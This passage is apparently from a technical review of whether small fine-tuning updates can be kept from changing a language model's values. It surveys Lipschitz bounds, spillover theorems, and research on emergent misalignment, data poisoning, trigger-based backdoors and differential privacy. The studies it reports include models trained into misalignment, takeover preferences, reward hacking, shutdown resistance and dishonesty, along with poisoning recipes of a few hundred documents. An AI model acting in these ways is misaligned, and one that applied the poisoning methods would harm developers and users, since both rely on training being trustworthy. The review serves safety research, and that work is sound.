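The term with M, a bound on third derivatives, covers the approximation error. The rest of the bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, so a budget of ρ = 0.01 allows a change of up to 7.1 percentage points, and an approximation error of another 0.01 raises this to 10. In practice, the developer chooses ρ by trying several values.

The Fisher information is hard to estimate for a large model. An estimate from 1,000 reference samples can detect movement in at most 1,000 independent directions, so in a model with 3 billion weights it assigns no penalty to movement in almost every direction. *SAFE-DRIFT* therefore works in a small subspace that includes the directions that matter most for the reference prompts. Like other limits on divergence, its bound applies only to the prompts measured.

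### Two copies of the same function

Even if someone measured L for one model, the result might not carry over to another model with identical behaviour. A network with two weights shows why:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two versions apart, although the distance between their weights is about 9.04.

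Both versions are then trained to raise the output at x = 1 from 1 towards 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.001. The first step changes each weight by 0.001 times the other. The first version moves to (1.001, 1.001), and its output becomes 1.002. The second moves to (10.0001, 0.11), and its output becomes 1.100. The same training step changes the second version's output about 50 times as much as the first's. To first order, the output changes in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first version and 100.01 for the second.

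Limiting how far the weights move, instead of the learning rate, does not solve the problem. If the weights in each version move by 0.01 in the direction that changes the output most, the first version's output changes by about 1.4% and the second's by 10%. With the weights (1,000, 0.001), the same limit would allow a change of about 1,000%. So no single constant bounds how much a given distance can change the output of every network that computes this function.

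In larger networks, too, weights can often change without affecting outputs. In a network of rectified linear units, for example, a developer can multiply one layer's weights and biases by ten, divide the next layer's weights by ten, and leave every output unchanged. This may be one reason the distance between weights predicted forgetting so poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, though they did not test that explanation.

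The example also shows that two models can behave identically in every test and still respond differently to the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that this can happen with language models after a single harmless update.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that a limit on weights alone cannot preserve safety. They write the change in a layer's output as the sum of two effects, one from the change in its weights and one from the change in the activations that reach it. Holding the layer's weights still removes only the first effect.

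That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. For a given input, the activations that reach a layer can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. The argument does show how a small change can grow. In a version of the two-weight network with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, raising w₁ by 0.01 changes the intermediate value by 0.01, which w₂ multiplies into a change of 0.1 in the output. To bound the effect, a developer would have to follow it through every later layer.

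### Relative change in each layer

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, do this by measuring how much each layer changes relative to its own size. For the two-weight network, their bound is

relative change in output ≤ (1 + |Δw₁|/|w₁|) · (1 + |Δw₂|/|w₂|) − 1.

In the example, the first version changes both weights by 0.1%, which gives a bound of 0.2%. The second changes one weight by 0.001% and the other by 10%, which gives a bound of 10%. Both bounds match what happened. Measuring relative change removes the ambiguity that made absolute distance misleading.

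Their theorem extends the idea to a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function. With N layers, the relative change in the output is at most

(bκ²)ᴺ · [(1 + r₁) · (1 + r₂) · … · (1 + r_N) − 1],

where r₁ to r_N are the relative changes in the layers. The number b compares the most and the least that the nonlinear function can scale its input. The condition number κ limits how unevenly a matrix stretches different inputs.

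The bound is useful in the ideal case, where b and κ both equal 1. Changing each of 32 layers by 0.1% then changes the output by at most 3.3%, and changing each by 1% changes it by at most 37.5%. But if κ is 2, the factor in front becomes 4³², or about 18 billion billion, and the bound puts practically no limit on how much the output can change, even when each layer changes by only 0.1%.

The theorem also requires the change in each layer to have a condition number no larger than κ. A low-rank adapter changes some directions and leaves the others unchanged, so the condition number of its change is infinite. The theorem therefore excludes one of the most common ways of making a small update. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a little noise in the updates would often meet the condition, which may be true of full fine-tuning but not of an adapter, whose change is exactly low-rank. The theorem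 also doesn't cover attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens.

Experiments support the general form of the result. Bernstein and colleagues disturbed trained networks with 2 and 16 layers by increasing amounts. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the gradient changed roughly exponentially with the relative size of the disturbance, while the 2-layer network was much less sensitive. From this they derived a training method whose learning rate sets the relative change in each layer. In an idealised model of a 32-layer network, a gradient step is guaranteed to reduce the training loss if it changes each layer by less than about 2.2%.

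That is a real theory of learning rates, but it is meant to predict whether training will make progress. It concerns the size of the output vector, and a small relative change in that vector can reverse a decision. Suppose a model gives scores of 10.0 to refusing and 9.8 to complying. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, makes refusal 55% likely. Changing the scores by 3.3% of the pair's length as a vector can lower that to about 39%. If the model always takes the more likely option, it switches from refusing to complying.

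### Networks trained to be insensitive

A developer could train the network to have a small Lipschitz constant instead of estimating the constant after training. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by limiting the size of every weight matrix throughout training.

Their constants measure sensitivity to the input. Fine-tuning theory requires a measure of sensitivity to the weights, but the two are closely related. A change in an early layer's weights reaches the output through all the later layers, and how much it grows on the way depends on how sensitive those layers are to their own inputs.

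An ordinary transformer has no such global constant, because standard attention has no limit on its sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the scaling of attention, altered the connections that carry information past each layer, and removed the usual normalisation. Computing a network's exact constant is also very hard, so they combined bounds for its parts into a bound for the whole.

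On a small model trained on Shakespeare, the method gave a bound below 2 and an accuracy of 60%. A 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text was much harder to constrain.

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| No bound (ordinary training) | 39.4% |

Under the last of the enforced bounds, the output is guaranteed to move by no more than 1 only if the input changes by no more than 10⁻²⁶⁴. That guarantee is useless, and the model is tiny by current standards.

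The true sensitivity is probably far lower. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that the constrained model operates far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues think a different architecture, or something better than a single global bound, could help. A local constant that holds only near the company's weights might be much smaller. But the company would have to prove that it holds throughout the region that training can reach, because sampling a few nearby points could miss a point where the model is much more sensitive.

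A small Lipschitz constant also doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour is hard to change. Dividing all of a model's output scores by 1,000 divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000 and leaves the same token in first place. But the gap between the top two tokens' scores shrinks by the same factor, so their order is as easy to reverse as before. A bound protects behaviour only if it is small compared with these gaps, which vary from one context to another.

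### How one example shifts another prediction

The theories so far ask how much an update could change the outputs at most. Ren and Sutherland (2024) ask what a given update will do to a given prediction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for one step of training on an input x with the correct output y. The change in the log probabilities at another input, x′, is

Δ log π(x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y) + an error of order η².

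G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's output scores, and it is large when the prediction at x is far from the target. K measures how much the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same weights. A converts a change in scores into a change in log probabilities.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 2% of the time and with "Sorry" otherwise. It then takes one training step on a harmless request for which both openings are equally likely and "Sure" is correct. If K acts as a single number and η · K is 0.01, the step raises the probability of "Sure" on the harmful request to about 2.02%. If 100 steps had the same effect, the probability would reach 5.3%. In practice, G shrinks as the model learns the harmless example, and training on other examples may lower the probability. If K were zero, the harmless example would not affect the reply to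 the harmful request.

The account explains how training on harmless data can weaken refusals. It also explains the two-weight network, where K at x = x′ = 1 is w₁² + w₂², the quantity that differed by a factor of 50.

If the company halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the first-order changes add up to about the same total. The error in the first-order estimate falls to a quarter for each step, so the total error halves. The slower run is easier to predict, but the model does not end much closer to where it started.

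Applying the formula to a language model takes a lot of computation. The model that Latif and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so K has about 23 billion entries for each pair of inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the account to reduce unnecessary refusals, and applies it only to the first token of the response to keep the computation manageable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it derives a score that identifies damaging tokens before an update, so training can reduce their influence.

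This is the most detailed of the theories and the most useful for deciding which examples to train on. But it predicts the change only at a specified input. To describe a change in values, we would need its prediction for every input that bears on them, and K also changes during training.

### When a small edit must change other outputs

The results so far give upper bounds or local predictions. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound. Under certain conditions, a model that learns a few new examples must also change its outputs on other inputs, even if its weights hardly move.

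The theorem depends on the directions in which training moves the weights. At the start of training, the gradients for the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions called the tangent space. Moving the weights at right angles to this space has no first-order effect on those examples, so gradient descent stays almost entirely within it as long as the weights move only a little.

Awasthi and colleagues then take a second set of inputs, where the developer wants the model's outputs to stay the same. For each direction in the tangent space, they compute the root-mean-square change in the outputs on this second set per unit of movement. The smallest of these values is the tangent-space overlap, γ. If γ is above zero, the model cannot move in any of the directions it uses for learning without changing its outputs on the second set.

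Let r be the size of the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples, and let σ be the most that one unit of movement can change its outputs on them. With the outputs in their original scale, the theorem gives

½ · (average squared change on the second set) ≥ c · (γ · r/σ)²,

where c is a fixed positive constant. The proof has a simple core. To remove an error of size r, the weights must move a distance of roughly r/σ or more. Each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least γ, so the total change there is at least about γ · r/σ. The rest of the proof shows that the curvature of the network does not cancel this effect.

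For example, suppose a developer wants to raise the output of the two-weight model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ by 1 at the input (1, 0) without changing it at (0.6, 0.8). The gradient at (1, 0) points along the first weight, so gradient descent raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ alone. This raises the output at (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. Here r and σ are both 1 and γ is 0.6, so the spillover is exactly γ · r/σ.

Another solution is to raise θ₁ by 1 and lower θ₂ by 0.75. This gives the desired change at (1, 0) without spillover to (0.6, 0.8), where the two effects cancel. But it moves the weights a distance of 1.25 instead of 1, so a rule that minimizes movement would exclude it.

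A penalty on weight movement does not help in this example, because there is still 0.6 of spillover for every unit of learning. A penalty strong enough to halve the change in θ₁ halves the spillover to 0.3, but the model also learns only half of what the developer wanted.

Being far from the training data does not make an input safe either. At (6, 8), which is much further from (1, 0), the output rises by 6.

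Awasthi and colleagues tested these predictions on linear models, small two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, then changed the labels of a few examples from the first population and fine-tuned on them. With 32 fine-tuning examples, as they increased the number of directions the two populations shared from none to all, the average squared change on the second population rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. In separate runs, they made the second population more spread out, which put it further from the fine-tuning data, and the spillover grew.

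They also trained the attention model with a penalty for moving away from its original weights. The penalty substantially reduced the movement, but the spillover remained large when the overlap was large. In this experiment, keeping the update small did not prevent other outputs from changing.

The theorem applies to a much narrower setting than the fine-tuning of a real chat model. It assumes a squared-error loss, while language models usually train on the log probability of the next token. It also assumes that training reduces the error on the fine-tuning examples to zero and that the weights stay in a region where the gradients hardly change. Awasthi and colleagues say their explanation still needs a detailed test on real language models.

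The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is then a minimum over more directions. In the two-weight example, adding a fine-tuning example at (0, 1) makes the tangent space cover the whole plane. Moving the weights along (0.8, −0.6) does not affect the output at (0.6, 0.8), so γ falls to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, though training may still change that output. The problem arises sooner when a model has many possible outputs. A single next-token example for a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could already involve that many directions.

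Finally, the theorem measures how much outputs change, not whether the change is bad. If the company's edit makes the model slightly more polite in every conversation, that also counts as spillover. The theorem therefore undermines the claim that a small weight change leaves all other behaviour the same, but it does not show that a small weight change alters values.

### From the outputs to the values

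The company can avoid the first two steps by measuring the KL divergence between the old and new models directly. This is the best reply to the sceptical view, and it succeeds for behaviour in the measured contexts. If a value were a list of probabilities, such as the chance of refusing each request on a fixed list, a limit on the change in outputs would also limit the change in that value, with the constant C equal to 1.

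A model's values include what it aims for in situations that no test covers. Suppose one model keeps customers' data private because it values their privacy, and another does so only when it expects someone to check. If every test makes it seem that someone is checking, the two models can produce the same outputs and still differ in this value. The difference in their outputs is then zero, and multiplying it by any finite constant C still gives zero, so it can't bound the difference in their values.

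A model's output can also change a lot without its values changing, as when a company trains it to use a house format. A constant large enough to cover the dangerous cases would give an enormous upper bound on value change for this harmless one.

Internal activations might offer another way to define the scale. Latif and colleagues note that if the activations have a Lipschitz constant, the same argument limits the change along any fixed direction inside the model, including one associated with refusal. The company could then state a limit on something closer to a disposition than a list of answers is. But no one has measured this constant either, and even if the activation along that direction stayed the same, later layers could use it differently.

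The lack of a theorem does not show that values usually move far. They could still be very stable under ordinary fine-tuning, and experiments could show this before anyone explains it. Even a theory with known constants would not rule out abrupt change during training, because a large constant allows a steep change over a short distance. For now, the company can state how far the model's weights moved and how much its outputs changed on the prompts it measured. To claim that the model's values changed only a little, the company has to test those values, because the learning rate and number of steps are not enough to establish this.

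## Whether a small dataset can cause only a small change

If a developer can't bound an update's effect from its size, they might hope to bound it from the training data. The company in the example has only a few thousand customer-service dialogues, none about weapons, politics or deception. Awasthi and colleagues describe a common intuition that a large model should learn a few examples without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

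### How much information a few examples carry

Information theory gives some basis for the intuition that a small dataset can cause only a small change. An answer that a model would have given with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information for that model. If each of 208 answers had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole dataset would carry about 2,070 bits, or 260 bytes. To answer every question as a person from the 1830s would, a model starting from scratch would have to learn about the period's politics, medicine, transport and manners, which would fill many books. No training method could get that much from 260 bytes, and the same reasoning applies to any new set of values.

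The reply is that a language model can already write as a helpful assistant, a Victorian naturalist or a villain before fine-tuning, because its original training text includes writing by and about all kinds of people. The fine-tuning data may only have to determine which character answers, and picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how few examples that could require. Suppose a model initially favours the assistant over a nineteenth-century character by a million to one, and the character is four times as likely as the assistant to give each training answer. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the character by four. After 10 examples the odds are about even, and after 20 the model favours the character by about a million to one.

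Real models follow this calculation only loosely. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* treats changes of character as updates of this kind, and reports that examples in a prompt can cause some of them without any training. But prompting with examples failed for three datasets that do change a model's character when developers train on them. The calculation therefore shows that a small dataset could be enough, but can't predict how many examples a given change will take.

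### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the best-known example by accident and describe it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No", and it went on to give misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code.

The dataset has about 6,000 examples, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In each one, the assistant writes insecure code that the user did not ask for, and gives no warning. Some of Betley and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring values than counting refusals does. In one, the model chooses between "AI should help humanity" and "AI should take over humanity". In another, the model completes a wish about its enemies, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "torture" and "convince" as the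 next word.

*Emergent Misalignment* used control datasets to find out which feature of the data mattered. One contained 6,000 examples of secure code, and another contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with an educational purpose. The educational control shows that insecure code is not enough by itself to cause emergent misalignment. Drawing also on earlier research into training that removes refusals, the paper concludes that emergent misalignment is a different effect, and that a dataset causes it only if the data implicitly encodes malicious intent.

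The effect appears in many models and is clearest in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues also found it in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers for two ways of labelling the speakers in a conversation.

| Fine-tuning data | Speakers labelled "User_1" and "User_2" | Speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.6% | 2.6% |
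| Insecure code | 5.6% | 58.2% |

With insecure code, the rate was about ten times as high when the labels presented the model as an assistant. The number of examples cannot explain this difference, which fits the idea that the data change which character the model plays when it answers as an assistant.

Dataset size still matters. Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when they trained on fewer distinct examples, and training for more epochs on the same examples did not increase misalignment. This supports part of the information argument, since a repeated example adds no new information. But they found this trend in one kind of data, and it does not establish a number of examples below which every dataset is safe.

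The effect also depends on how well the model learns the narrow task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule taught the model the advice equally well while keeping it much better aligned. They also built two datasets from real answers on a chemistry forum, one from the highest-rated answers and one from the lowest-rated. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more.

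A dataset's effect also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints from different stages of a model's original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly from stage to stage. A developer therefore cannot predict a dataset's effect from its size and contents alone.

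### Diluting the insecure code

If the outcome depended on the proportion of harmful data, adding harmless data should reduce the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by mixing the insecure code with various proportions of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This seemed to solve the problem on ordinary prompts. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

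The result changed when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which made the context resemble the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Cutting the share of insecure code by more than three quarters reduced GPT-4o's rate by only about a tenth. A company that tested the diluted model only on ordinary questions would have missed nearly all of this misalignment.

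### Whether the model switches characters

Research on internal activations gives the character explanation some direct support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activation associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, reversed the misalignment. If a few examples can activate a character, a few can plausibly deactivate it too, but the coding-prompt results are a reason to test such repairs in more than one context.

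Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, mapped how models represent personality traits and found that harmful fine-tuning left the representation largely intact. Directions they located in the original model still controlled the fine-tuned model's behavior. Removing these directions raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to below 3%. The fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model used its representation of personality without replacing it.

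Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. They fine-tuned six kinds of model on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and tested them on 822 prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to take on a bad character, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour to similar prompts and does not switch the whole model to an evil persona.

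The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best result. The two explanations may be compatible, since a model could adopt a different character more readily in contexts that resemble its training data. Rewriting the data as code or as advice, with the content unchanged, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Under either explanation, what the examples resemble and what they imply matter as much as their number.

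### The archaic bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues used a much smaller dataset. The training examples asked for the name of a bird, and the answers were 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. After this training, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona on questions that had nothing to do with birds, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homeopathic Learning*. Models with publicly available weights showed a much weaker effect.

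This is the strongest evidence against the simple information argument. The 208 names contain nothing about the politics or technology of the 1830s. They only made one period more likely than another, so the rest of the persona must have come from the model's earlier training.

Other datasets in the study were of similar size or smaller. One used 90 examples to give a model a different persona, which appeared on all kinds of prompts. When the researchers added 3,000 harmless examples written by the model itself, the persona appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, a feature that had accompanied the 90 examples in training. The study's datasets also produced a pro-Israel slant, which is closer to a change of values than an old-fashioned style is. A persona rate mostly measures whether an answer sounds as if it came from another time, not whether the model would also act on the opinions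 of that time.

### When harmless data strengthens the effect

Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird-name experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. They put the name Michael in front of each request for a bird and trained on 600 examples with archaic answers. The persona appeared in at most 10% of answers to later questions that contained the name. This result is consistent with the view that a small dataset causes only a small change.

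They then added 20,000 harmless examples, in which people with other names asked the same questions and received bird names still in use. The persona rate for questions from Michael rose to 71.9% in the Qwen model and 77.3% in the Gemma model, and stayed low for other names. These rates may be too high, because the researchers found that the automated judge scoring the answers was lenient. With only 100 archaic examples in a set of the same total size, the Gemma model's rate was 7.7%, so the number of archaic examples still mattered.

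Fewer bad examples also produced more misalignment when the examples showed reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's grading criterion without doing what the task is for. Each example included an instruction asking for this behaviour. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on such examples, 6.7% of its answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when the examples made up only 20% of a training set of the same size and the rest were the model's own normal answers.

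Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, training can't distinguish which of them goes with the unusual behaviour, and it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Harmless examples of the same task without the trigger correct this mistake, so the model learns to associate the behaviour with the trigger. With n_p bad and n_c harmless examples, the fraction of the behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation is

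L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)).

q measures how closely the harmless examples match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. a and c represent the strength of training's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching harmless examples raises it to 76%. But with only 100 bad examples, L stays below 6.3% however much harmless data the developer adds.

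In the experiment that this calculation imitates, a model trained on 5,000 number sequences from a German-speaking model never answered in German. When trained on the same sequences plus 100,000 harmless ones, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. The formula is less reliable for larger amounts of bad data. It predicts that bad examples alone never have much effect, but 50,000 or more were enough to teach the Gemma model the behaviour.

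Testing a small dataset on its own therefore can't show that it is harmless as part of a larger one. Suppose a contractor supplies 600 of the company's dialogues, and the company trains a copy of its model on only those 600 to check for problems. Even if it finds none, the company's other dialogues could provide the contrast that makes the bad pattern learnable. The company has to test the model trained on the full dataset.

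### Small datasets that look ordinary

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small datasets that look normal on inspection, unlike lists of archaic bird names. Each dataset had about 150 question-and-answer pairs. The search favoured those that made a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model more often show one of eight target behaviours, which included resisting shutdown, threatening the user and preferring academia. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed checks by separate automated judges.

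Many of these datasets looked as natural to the judges as real training data. Machine-learning specialists who read some of them predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A recent OpenAI model was right in 86%. The researchers also trained five other models on the datasets. These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The side effects that were hardest for automated readers to predict transferred less often, in 53% of cases.

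These results show that a small, ordinary-looking dataset can change such behaviour, but not that 150 ordinary examples usually change a model's values. The researchers selected the datasets for their side effects, the increases were often modest, and some effects disappeared when they repeated the training. They also suspect that resistance to shutdown appeared to rise partly because the trained models engaged with the question where the original model would have given a disclaimer.

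Ye and colleagues cite a similar problem in a commercial model. Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills made it more dishonest. The company discovered this only after releasing the model.

### The number of poisoned documents

Limiting the share of bad data also may not work, because a large body of good data doesn't necessarily swamp a small amount of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect every model, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

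The models in these experiments produced gibberish after a trigger or, in a related experiment, switched from English to German. These are narrow behaviours, not values. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, so clean data can help reverse a change even when it doesn't prevent one. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of examples when the behaviour was complying with harmful requests after a trigger, which is closer to a value, but that experiment used fine-tuning. More generally, a small number of fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's refusals.

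The results partly support the information argument, because too few documents had no detectable effect. But the minimum varies by behaviour and model, and nobody could have derived the figure of 250 from a theory. The bird-name result also shows that fewer examples can be enough to change a model's persona.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which comes from privacy research, guarantees that a training procedure produces nearly the same distribution of models whether or not the dataset contains any particular example. The usual method caps how much each example can contribute to an update, then adds random noise to mask the remaining influence.

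*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Then

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. S can contain every model with some property, such as every model that would deceive its users when it expects no one to check. The guarantee holds even if the developer can't test for the property or has never thought of it. It therefore covers a model's values directly, without a theory that connects values to weights or outputs.

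If the datasets differ in k examples, the developer can apply the inequality k times, changing one example each time. With δ = 0, the probability of any property rises by a factor of at most exp(k·ε). At ε = 0.1, this limit is e¹, or about 2.7, for 10 examples and e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, for 250. The table shows the effect on a property that would otherwise appear in one training run in a million.

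| Examples that differ | Highest probability at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 3 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.7 in a million | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ε = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for 10 bad examples, which is a strong guarantee, but the guarantee is useless against the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 250 examples would require an ε of 0.004. Harmless data strengthened the effect of the archaic bird names, but it can't strengthen the effect of 10 bad examples beyond this limit, because the factor doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

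The δ term also grows with the number of examples. According to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), for k examples it is δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If ε is 0.1 and δ is 1 in 100,000, the term for 10 examples is about 160 in a million, far more than the 2.7 in a million in the table. For 93 examples it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability at all. A developer who wants to exclude rare dispositions therefore needs a much smaller δ as well as a small ε.

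The same inequality applies to the average of any rate between 0 and 1. If models trained without 10 suspicious dialogues would comply with 2% of harmful requests on average, then including those dialogues at ε = 0.1 can raise the average to at most 5.4%, ignoring δ. With 40 suspicious dialogues, the bound exceeds 100%.

Other methods can certify a model against bad data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses pointwise certificates, which cover individual predictions. These could protect the answer to a known request but do not cover a model's values in general.

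### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee compares two training runs, one with the k examples and one without them. It doesn't compare the trained model with the reference model that the company tested. To bound the effect of all its fine-tuning data, the company would have to set k to the total number of dialogues. With 3,000 dialogues and ε = 0.1, the factor is e³⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. The 6,000 insecure-code examples would give e⁶⁰⁰.

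The company could reduce ε to 1/3,000, so that the whole dataset can raise the probability of any property by a factor of at most 2.7. But the bound also applies to the properties the company wants to teach. If a house format would appear in 1 in 10,000 replies without the data, the fine-tuned model would use it in at most 2.7 in 10,000 on average.

Even then, the comparison would be with a model that had received the noise but no data. Noise alone can do damage, as it did to refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The company would have to test how the noise affects its model before using the 2% figure as a starting point.

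Private training is more useful when the good lesson appears in thousands of examples and the bad one in only a few. At ε = 0.1, the limit on the effect of 3,000 examples is more than loose enough for the model to learn the house format, while the limit for 10 bad examples is tight. Private training therefore protects against a few bad dialogues in a large dataset. It doesn't help if the whole dataset carries an unwanted implication, as the insecure code and the bird names did.

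Recent experiments with language models use much larger values of ε. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 3, 5 and 8. On four measures of usefulness, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.80–0.99 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.44–0.77 at ε = 3. The scores of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell less, from 0.87–0.995 to 0.79–0.96. Raising ε from 3 to 8 improved each score by at most 0.03, but weakened the guarantee for a single example from a factor of 20 to about 3,000.

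The actual influence of a few examples may be far below these limits. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which reviews private fine-tuning, tested ε at 0.5, 2 and 8 and found that attempts to detect whether an example was in the training data succeeded about equally often at all three. That is encouraging about ordinary examples, but these attempts measure what a model reveals about its data and don't test whether a few examples chosen to change its values would succeed. The formal guarantee stops limiting the probability of a one-in-a-million property at five examples when ε = 3, and at 28 when ε = 0.5, the strictest of these settings.

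## Whether a penalty holds when the data push towards bad values

Suppose some of the company's customer-service dialogues contain harmful advice and nobody has noticed. The company could fine-tune with a KL penalty, hoping to keep the model from becoming harmful on other subjects. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning models, under an explicit limit, on the kind of narrow harmful data that causes emergent misalignment. Their results differ mainly because they limited different quantities and measured them in different contexts.

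### What the penalty can do on the harmful data

Suppose that the reference model gives a certain harmful answer with probability q, and that every training example for that context contains this answer. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty of weight λ then minimises

−ln p + λ · KL(new‖reference),

where p is the answer's probability under the new model. If the only alternative is a refusal, the minimum is at

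ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(q/(1−q)) + 1/(λp).

At λ = 0.1, an answer that starts at a probability of 2% ends at 99.8%, and one that starts at one in a million ends at about 69%. Raising λ to 1 reduces these final probabilities to 32% and 8.7%. The penalty therefore has to be strong to prevent the model from learning the harmful answer, but a penalty that strong also makes it harder to learn any harmless answer that is equally unlikely under the reference model.

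In a context with no training examples, the first term disappears and only the penalty remains. Any positive λ then makes p = q the best solution, so the penalty does not compete directly with the task. Contexts still share weights, so training on one can change behaviour in another. But a penalty measured outside the harmful data can push against the spread of bad behaviour without penalising what the model learns to do on that data.

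### A penalty measured on the harmful data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the penalty during training on harmful data. They trained low-rank adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using four datasets: insecure code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples. To measure broad misalignment, they asked the model 8 open-ended questions, each in 3 formats. They wanted a defence that would let the model learn the narrow task, even a harmful one, without the harm spreading, so they also asked 30 held-out questions from the trained domain.

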